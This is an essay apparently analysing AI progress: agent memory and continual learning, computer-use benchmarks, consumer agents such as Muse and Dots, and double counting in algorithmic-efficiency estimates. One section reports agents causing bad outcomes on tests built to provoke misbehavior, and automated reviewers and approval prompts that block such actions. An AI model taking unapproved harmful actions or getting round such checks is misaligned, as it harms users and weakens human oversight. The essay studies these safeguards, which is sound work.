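OpenAI says ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024. At first, users had to ask it to remember things, and these memories could go stale. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes a background process called "dreaming" that OpenAI added in April 2025 to pick out useful information from past chats. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a 2026 upgrade raised factual recall from 67.9% to over 82% by OpenAI's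 own measure.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can carry a user's preferences, a project's conventions and known pitfalls from one session to the next. But the feature's documentation, OpenAI's *Memories*, tells teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate file that they maintain themselves. An employer would expect an employee to remember such rules after hearing them once.

### The saxophone lesson

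In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that notes can't solve the problem. He wrote that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practice. Language models lack this ability, which he calls continual learning.

He compares the way users have to teach a language model to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they were.

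Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. They stayed at 5, while his human editors kept getting better. He expected summaries to work poorly outside software, where less of the relevant knowledge is in text. Even in software, Claude Code would undo an optimization that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

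One of his examples partly undercuts the argument. When he wrote essays with a model, its first four paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. The model then began to make good suggestions, but it lost everything when the session ended. So it could learn his style from a few corrections but had no way to keep what it had learned, which is closer to a missing resource than a missing skill. If saving the four corrected paragraphs and showing them to the model next time works, the problem is partly storage. The saxophone comparison fits better where the lesson can't be written down, or where the useful examples would fill many context windows.

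Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply that learning on the job matters and shared Patel's rough date of 2032. But he thought reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does, with the model noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he called these differences of degree and noted that both were shrinking. He also suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcast tools, and that nobody had yet made this easy for customers.

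Greenblatt's other objection has held up less well. He wrote that something other than memory limited the models on most useful tasks, since they couldn't yet match a programmer given three hours. Agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a person a day or more. As the other limits ease, poor memory accounts for a larger share of what still holds the models back.

A forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, also replied and gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028. He expected developers to begin with a crude method, fine-tuning a model on data from its work every week and later every day, until AI researchers found a better one. His date assumes that AI will speed up AI research, so it is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

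Patel sharpened his argument that December in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), noting that laboratories were paying to train models on web browsers and Excel in advance. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. That doesn't quite follow, because people who learn well on the job still go to school first. He also predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that laboratories would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level learning would take another 5 to 10 years.

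### Thirty days at work

*SCLATE*, an Apple study (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models as agents on work that stretched over many sessions, with 346 graded exchanges across 30 simulated workdays. Claude Code's built-in notes raised accuracy for all ten, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, went from 48.6% to 60.4% with the notes, and reached 74.0% when a separate memory system was added. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, adding a memory system to the built-in notes made the results worse.

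Even with saved memory off, the agents could search transcripts of their earlier sessions. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent 7.6% of its tool calls on this, while no other model spent more than 1.6%. It also had the best scores without saved memory. The other models mostly left their transcripts unread, so having access was not enough to get them to use their past work.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents customer-service tasks at a simulated bank with about 700 policy documents. The agents attempted each task four times and saved a rule after each attempt. Compared with document search alone, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also benefited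 from rules the other had written.

The researchers' company makes the memory system. The gains also come from repeating the same tasks, sometimes after seeing the answer. Given this help, the failures are more informative than the successes. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of those but failed the other 62 on every attempt.

The hardest of these tests is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 professional tasks of five assignments each. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist before it can move on. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second try. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

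Most of the decline in the completion rate comes from ordinary failures adding up, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so the low final rate doesn't show that the agent lost track as the work went on. Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments. Of the tasks still in progress at each later stage, it passed 66% at the second, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth (calculated from the published rates). It didn't clearly improve with experience, though the later assignments have longer checklists. *Continual Learning Exam* did not include runs with memory wiped between tasks, which would be needed to measure what the agents had learned.

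### Training on the job

All the agents in those comparisons had fixed weights. Companies have good reasons not to update a model after every shift. Tablan and colleagues list the cost of training, the need to repeat safety tests for each update, and catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites what the model learned before.

Jung and colleagues also tried changing the weights. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the first 20 simulated days, using a larger teacher model that could see the corrections for each exchange. They then tested the small model on the last 10 days. These are the results in Claude Code, with and without a memory system called Mem0:

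| | No saved memory | With Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| After training | 16.8% | 21.8% |

Notes alone added less than a point and training alone added almost eight, but combining them added more than the sum of those gains, perhaps because the trained model had learned to use its notes. In a related setup where the model wrote the memory entries itself, training raised the share of entries that recorded a procedural rule from 24% to 41%. In a separate experiment on repository bugs, training taught the same small model to read far less of each file. The share of tasks on which it hit its context limit fell from 98% to 31%, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.8% to 26.5%.

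This supports Greenblatt's view that ordinary training can supply some of the missing skill. But accuracy is still very low, only three of the six setups improved significantly on the last 10 days, and the researchers trained the model once rather than continuously. The larger models in the same study gained much more from notes, so training may add less for them.

A short context window no longer limits an agent that needs to look something up. Developers have worked around the lack of long-term memory with notes and searches, which help every model tested over a month of simulated work but leave out much of what an employee would retain. Agents still mostly can't get steadily better at a job. The longest of these tests simulates 30 workdays, which is much shorter than the six months in Patel's bet about an AI video editor.

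## Giving a model a computer

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner wrote that he thought computer use was the most straightforward of the three steps to a remote worker, but that models would also have to think for longer to make the most of a computer on long projects. Models now have computers, and the best of them outscore the people in the original test on short tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour or two, the best published results are still below 50%.

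### How a model operates a computer

A computer-use agent runs in the same kind of loop as a coding agent, except that the scaffold sends the model a screenshot at each step and the model responds with a click, typed text or a keyboard shortcut. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or reaches the step limit.

Suppose a presentation is open and the user wants copies of the last two slides. The model might output "click(300, 540)", where the numbers are a pixel position on the screen. If the next screenshot shows the correct slide selected, the model can add the other slide to the selection and look for a "duplicate" command. If the click landed slightly too low and selected something else, the model has to detect the error.

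Some agents also receive the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and windows on the screen, with their positions. The model then doesn't have to judge positions from an image, but the tree can be very long, and some programs support it poorly. Other agents can run commands. Such an agent can fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it by writing a few lines of Python, which avoids most of the clicking.

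### OSWorld from 5% to 90%

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each attempt. The tasks involve ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor, and a script checks the final state of the machine. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent is supposed to recognize this. Computer science students who hadn't used the software before solved 72.4% of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each.

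The 2026 scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results.

| Date | System | Input | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4V | Screenshots | 5.3% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 12.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Screenshots | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Best complete agent system | Varies by system | 90.2% |

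The students' 72% is only roughly comparable with today's scores, because the test has changed since they took it. According to a review by Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 altered most of the instructions, and the developers have since changed about 10% of them again. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change or disappear.

Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the agent has to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a noon pickup, which isn't in the instruction. In another, the agent is told to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts any smaller size, even an unreadable 10%. With this many errors, 90% may be close to the highest score an agent can legitimately get, but the errors are far too few to explain a rise from 5% to 86%.

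### Access, scaffolding and training

Computer access explains none of that rise, because GPT-4V already had that access in 2024. It could see the same screen as the students and use the same mouse and keyboard, but it failed about 95% of the tasks.

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had written down a correct plan. They called this "strong planning but weak execution". The models also didn't know the software well. One agent, asked to reduce an image's brightness, tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. In another experiment, the researchers took 28 tasks that agents did relatively well on, then moved or shrank the windows or cluttered the screen with other programs. Success fell by 60 to 80%. In the terms used earlier, giving the models a computer only exposed a skill they lacked.

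Scaffolding made a large difference at first. Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshots raised GPT-4V's score from 5.3% to 12.2%, presumably because the tree listed positions that the model was bad at judging. The same addition lowered the score of Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 5.8% to 3.5%. Command lines helped too. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. At the time of its review, agents with code tools scored considerably higher than agents without them.

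By August 2026, the best complete system scored only about 4 points higher than Claude Fable 5, which had neither the tree nor code tools. The two may use different models, so the gap isn't a clean measure of scaffolding, but its small size suggests that scaffolding added little.

Most of the improvement must therefore have come from training. Companies' reports don't show how much of it was training on computer tasks. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but also credits years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right spot in a screenshot of professional software, which is close to the skill GPT-4V lacked. Astra scored 92.7% on it without tools, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also updated the scaffold, but describes the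 benefit as speed. With the new model and scaffold together, agents finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast.

Aschenbrenner was right that developers would soon give models a computer. Providing access was easy, but teaching models to use one took about two more years of training. A forecaster who classifies computer use as unhobbling is therefore mostly counting gains from training.

### Small errors over many steps

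An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. A 50-step task succeeds about 36% of the time at 98% per step, and about 78% of the time at 99.5%. So an improvement of 1.5 percentage points per step, which would be hard to notice in a short demonstration, more than doubles the success rate.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from any of them, but neither assumption is quite true. An agent that doesn't know where the brightness setting is will fail every time it needs the setting, and an agent that opens the wrong menu can usually close it again. If an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps but notices and repairs three-quarters of those mistakes, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the success rate rises from 36% to 78% even though it makes mistakes just as often.

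OSWorld hardly tests this, because most of its tasks need fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes. The same laboratory's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to follow a tutorial, read messy receipts, trace orders through an email account and a bank account, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

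Claude Opus 4.8 solved 83.5% of the tasks on the older benchmark but completed only 20.6% on this one. That looks like a collapse, but the formula predicts most of it. Agents took about 30 steps per task on the old benchmark and an average of 318 on the new one, or 10.6 times as many. If the chance of a lasting error at each step stayed the same:

0.835^10.6 ≈ 0.15

So the longer tasks alone would have reduced the score to about 15%, slightly below the actual result. This calculation is rough because the 318-step figure is for the previous model, Opus 4.7, task lengths vary, and some failures on the old benchmark came from broken tasks. Still, it suggests that Opus 4.8 was no less reliable per step on the longer work. To complete 90% of tasks this long, an agent could make an unrepaired mistake only about once in 3,000 steps.

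The mistakes agents make have changed since 2024. GPT-4V planned well but clicked badly. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents now handle individual clicks and commands well, but they forget constraints, miss information that arrives midway, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. They spend less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. The change fits the idea that harder tasks keep exposing new handicaps, although these look more like missing skills than limits that somebody could remove.

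Scores have risen since June. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and the partial score gives credit for each one an agent passes. The results for the last three systems come from a Steel.dev leaderboard and OpenAI's announcement.

| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original June release |
| Simular's Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | $15.70 per task |
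| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | Tasks that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |

Partial scores overstate how much usable work a model completes. An expense claim with every receipt attached but the wrong total would pass most of its checkpoints, and somebody would still have to redo it. Test conditions also differ. OpenAI and *RSIAgent* (2026) use the same offline subset, which *RSIAgent* puts at 82 of the 108 tasks, while Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a partial score of 46.7% within 150 steps and Opus 4.7 a score of 20.3%, but only GPT-5.5 could send actions in batches. A model that sends several clicks at once gets more done in 150 steps, so an unknown part of that gap comes from the setup.

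Aschenbrenner's condition about longer thinking has held up, though each gain takes far more tokens than the last. Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% with maximum thinking, while GPT-5.5 leveled off near 13% with less than a fifth as many tokens.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI added computer access to ChatGPT in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a model that completes tasks "using its own computer", such as buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. The agents released in September 2026 also keep working when the user isn't there.

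Meta's Muse, which came first, can sign in to websites, fill out spreadsheets and make phone calls. OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenAI advertises Dots for ordinary office work and errands. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, booking travel, budgeting and debugging among the tasks.

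At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan could use Dots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that this was partly because the agents need so much computation. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost on December 2, and credited more efficient models. Inference costs were largely why access was restricted for those two months.

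Independent tests of these products are mostly journalists' trials. In the New York Times article *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, Tan (2026) describes using Muse for two weeks. It ordered groceries, scheduled meetings and set his fantasy football lineups. It also phoned his dental insurer, answered a security question, waited on hold and connected him to a person. He called it the most useful AI app he had ever used. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) found it better than expected. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) describes a trial that went less smoothly, in which a writer gave Muse access to email, credit cards and health data. There is less evidence about Dots, though Ortiz describes its reception as generally positive.

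Trials like these can show that an agent is useful but provide little evidence of how often it fails. If Muse fails at one errand in 50, a reviewer who gives it 50 errands still has a 36% chance of seeing no failures, by the same arithmetic as before. A 2% failure rate might be acceptable for grocery orders but not for bank transfers. In *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, Grush (2026) likes the idea of an agent that works quietly in the background, but refuses to use Muse partly because, he argues, deeper, round-the-clock control of a user's apps creates more chances for mistakes and security problems.

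### Limits that companies choose

Some of the remaining limits on these agents are deliberate. Users decide which accounts to connect. ChatGPT can complete purchases for Plus subscribers in the United States, but only with their approval. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to ask before any destructive or irreversible action, according to News Sniffer's archived news story *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*.

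An agent that can fill a shopping cart can also click the payment button. If OpenAI stopped requiring approval, the same model could complete purchases while its owner slept, as accurately as it shops today. Its OSWorld score wouldn't change, because the agent can already click on anything in the benchmark's virtual machine. Permission is a missing resource in the sense used earlier, but the company withholds it on purpose and can revoke it as quickly as it grants it.

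Anthropic recently removed a limit of this kind. It made automatic mode the default in its coding product, Claude Code, so an automated check now does much of the approving that users used to do. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, relays figures from Anthropic's announcement. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make human review look bad, because it was announcing the replacement, though Unless argues otherwise. But the 97% figure is plausible, since people often click through a long series of pop-ups. If it is right, asking users for approval had mostly been slowing the agent down.

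How soon companies can drop such limits depends partly on how the models behave without them. On OpenAI's internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, GPT-5.6 Sol caused bad outcomes in 22.0% of cases. An automated reviewer that can block actions reduced this to 4.3%. The next model, Astra, caused them in 2.4% of cases without the reviewer and 1.8% with it. Training had therefore prevented most of the bad outcomes that previously required a reviewer to block, which makes it easier for OpenAI to let the agent act alone. Users still have to agree, and Tan had to connect his bank accounts and email before Muse could do much for him.

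## What estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include

Training produced most of the improvement in computer use and part of the improvement from reasoning. Forecasters also count better training methods as algorithmic efficiency, so a forecast with separate entries for efficiency and unhobbling may count the same progress twice. Whether it does depends mainly on which models researchers tested to estimate efficiency. A forecaster can add unhobbling to an estimate from tests of base models, but an estimate from tests of finished chatbots and agents already includes much of it.

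### Half the compute every eight months

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It draws on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, all on WikiText or the Penn Treebank, two fixed collections of text.

The test results are losses. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, compared with 0.69 at 50%.

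Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to these losses, shown here roughly as Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, restates it:

loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The two q's represent the quality of the methods. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from a given amount of text as an older model did from twice as much. Ho and colleagues assumed that both q's grow at a steady rate and estimated the rates from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so growth in the q's reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss.

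"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, which is close to Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude (about 3.2).

This figure leaves out unhobbling because of how the test works. Suppose a text contains the words "37 times 48 is 1,776". A model with a calculator could work out the product correctly, but in the test it has to predict the digits immediately and can't call a tool. Instruction tuning doesn't help much, because a newspaper article contains no instruction to follow. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

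### Sixty times less compute in a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, December 2025) arrived at a rate about 20 times as high. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated how quickly the smallest training run that reached each level of capability had shrunk. He measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. Weighting the levels by how much he trusted them gave a factor of about 60× a year, and the median level gave 16×. His best guess for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

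The method is very sensitive to individual models. Epoch AI notes that one capability level implied progress of 30,000 times a year. But even the median is well above 2.8 times a year, partly because Scher's scores come from finished models. He counts reasoning models at their highest thinking setting, while his compute figures mostly cover only pretraining. When a company teaches a model to reason, its pretraining therefore appears to have become more efficient.

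One of Scher's checks shows how the two mix. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute. The two base models are about equally capable, so the tenfold saving is a real gain in pretraining. The finished version of the newer model, however, also reasons before it answers and does much better than the finished version of the older one. In a comparison of the finished models, both the compute saving and this improvement count as efficiency gains.

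Scher also measures catching up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, a form of distillation that the first company to reach a level can't use. Aschenbrenner was forecasting the best models, so Scher's rate of 60 would be wrong for his forecast even if it contained no unhobbling.

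### The same year counted two ways

Suppose a company triples its training compute in a year, a gain of about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It also finds methods that train an equally good base model with a third of the compute, which adds another 0.5 OOMs. Then it teaches the model to reason, which improves the finished product as much as training with 10 times the compute would, adding 1 OOM. If the gains multiply, total progress is about 2 OOMs, equivalent to using about 100 times the compute.

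One forecaster estimates efficiency from the base models and another from the finished models. Both then add 1 OOM for unhobbling.

| In OOMs | Efficiency from base models | Efficiency from finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unhobbling | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

The total of 2 is valid. The total of 3 is ten times too high because the 1.5 already includes the gain from reasoning. The forecaster who used finished models should have stopped after two rows. Stopping there would have made the estimate from base models ten times too low.

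Aschenbrenner mostly avoids double counting by leaving unhobbling out of his sum. But better prompts and post-training contributed to the nearly thousandfold fall he reports in the cost of solving MATH problems, so a forecaster who used that fall as the efficiency term and then added unhobbling would count some gains twice. The same applies to Anson Ho's best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, since he says it accounts for all training compute, including post-training.

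Real estimates based on finished models include only the techniques the benchmark allowed, so a new scaffold that nobody used in the tests would still be a separate gain. Ho thinks no existing estimate fully captures progress in post-training, partly because companies publish so little about how much compute post-training takes. A figure like Scher's therefore includes some unhobbling but probably not all of it, and adding all of unhobbling to the figure would count some of it twice.

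Even the valid total may be too high, since the gains may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to network design and training whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but found a gain of only 7.9x when they combined the changes. They didn't test reasoning, which could interact with pretraining differently.

Benchmarks can also give an estimate of efficiency that excludes unhobbling, if researchers test models with no post-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks because they were changing the training text and so couldn't compare losses on a fixed text. Better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year.

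That is far below Scher's rate, but unhobbling explains only part of the gap. Patel and Han's largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, and some methods help more at larger scales. Improvements to pretraining alone can also greatly reduce the compute needed by a company that is catching up. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute.

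### Doubts about the eight months

It is safer to add unhobbling to the loss-based figure, but that figure is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, its 95% interval with updated data is 1.5 to 64 times a year.

The trend in algorithmic efficiency implies that models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind this gain. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all the gains the team could find at small scale, including those from other papers, combined to less than a factor of 100.

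Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows with compute. So does the benefit of a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. In its tests, three improvements that work at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5x, while published estimates of the transformer's gain at large scale are 10x to 50x.

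Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example of why this matters. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, and nobody invents anything in between. The usual method would still report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though developers had only bought more chips. A forecaster who adds this "efficiency" to the transformer's record of improvement with compute counts the extra chips twice. So physical compute and algorithmic efficiency can also overlap, even without unhobbling.

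The scale argument rests on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, and they project their results across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. They also didn't measure the effect of better data themselves.

Whitfill objects to the statistics. The formula assumes that every laboratory in a given year has equally good methods, which is plainly false, and companies decide how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If companies with poor methods compensate by using more data, models trained on a lot of data will have higher loss than they would with better methods, so the fit will underestimate the value of data. It will then attribute too much of the fall in loss over the years to the passage of time, which the formula uses as a measure of better algorithms.

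There is some evidence of this. In controlled experiments, the exponent for data (β in the formula) is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill's first guess is that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be 6 years instead of 8 months. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill grants that it could have many other causes.

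The bias could also go the other way if the companies with the best methods also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulation, true progress was 45% a year, but the estimated rate was 93% in one case and 16.5% in the other. Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The loss-based figure still excludes unhobbling. But if the critics are right that pretraining methods improved more slowly, unhobbling accounts for a larger share of past progress than Aschenbrenner's "roughly similar magnitude" suggests.

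### Progress that efficiency may not express

Byrnes doubts that one rate can describe all this progress, and sorts it into five kinds. He says he has never trained a language model, and offers his estimates of the size of each kind as rough impressions.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimizers | Under 10 times since 2018, apart from the transformer with well-chosen settings |
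| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, no number |
| Optimizations for a particular setup | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20 times over a hasty first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Experts' work, outputs of stronger models | Important, no number |
| Changes "not really quantifiable" as efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

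The last row covers most of what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling, although Byrnes gives long context a separate row. The earlier rows are enough to explain some large savings. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a small open model called nanochat can now be trained to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop might break down as 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (data).

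He is right that efficiency is a poor unit for measuring gains from tools, as Toolformer's calendar showed. Reasoning is less clear-cut, because Epoch AI did convert the gain from reasoning training into compute. But its estimates varied so much between tests that a forecaster who uses a single number for reasoning is averaging over very different tasks.

The idea that efficiency estimates miss much of AI progress goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, but argued that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than this gain in efficiency.

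Their measurement starts only once a capability exists. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the factor of 44 doesn't include the gain from AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown think advances of this kind might amount to a factor of 100 or more. For example, they imagine scaling up DQN, an earlier method for learning video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, and guess that it could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute. With a still earlier method as the baseline, the factor becomes astronomical, because the alternative is trying every possible move. They say such a number might not mean much, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

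This argument gives forecasters a reason to count more than efficiency, but not a reason to attribute all the remaining progress to unhobbling. AlexNet and AlphaGo came from new ways of building and training systems, not from removing a limit on a finished model.

### Base models and finished models since 2023

OpenAI's loss figures, published in November 2026, show that base models and finished models improved at different times. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token in OpenAI's test code a geometric-mean probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 47%. These percentages come from converting the log-perplexities of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 that overfeed.news lists.

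Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except that GPT-4.5 was a larger model. Yet progress sped up in that period on most of the capability measures that Epoch AI studied, whereas a forecaster who tracked only loss would have expected it to slow down.

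Loss depends on both compute and efficiency, so efficiency can improve while loss stays flat if a company uses better methods to train an equally good base model with less compute. OpenAI may have done this with GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Separating the effects of compute and efficiency requires each model's training compute, which OpenAI didn't publish with the losses. Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the x-axis.

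The missing compute figures also make it hard to interpret Cotra and Denain's finding that loss fell seven times faster from February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) complains that they left out the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of research at once in a model that came out around March. If so, much of the drop in loss came from delayed spending and a backlog of ideas, and extending the new trend would greatly overestimate future progress.

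The graph may mislead in other ways. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

So far the faster fall in loss hasn't produced a matching break in two broad indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5, which hypothesizes that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If this is right, the value of a better base model depends on how well the finished model can think at length, so a forecaster can't just add the gains from a better base model to those from longer thinking.

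The best estimate of how much progress doesn't show up in loss comes from open models, because anyone can test their base versions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each one's base-model loss and release date. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) doesn't show up in loss. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which answers one common objection to OpenAI's figures, at least for open models.

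A forecaster can redo the earlier sum with these numbers by adding the 6.4 points a year associated with lower loss to the other 6.9, which gives 13.3. Adding 6.9 for unhobbling to the full trend counts it twice and gives 20.2, about 50% too high. However, the 6.9 includes everything developers do after pretraining, such as spending far more on reinforcement learning, so not all of it is unhobbling. Ivanov also warns that the result may not hold for the leading closed models.

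### One category or two

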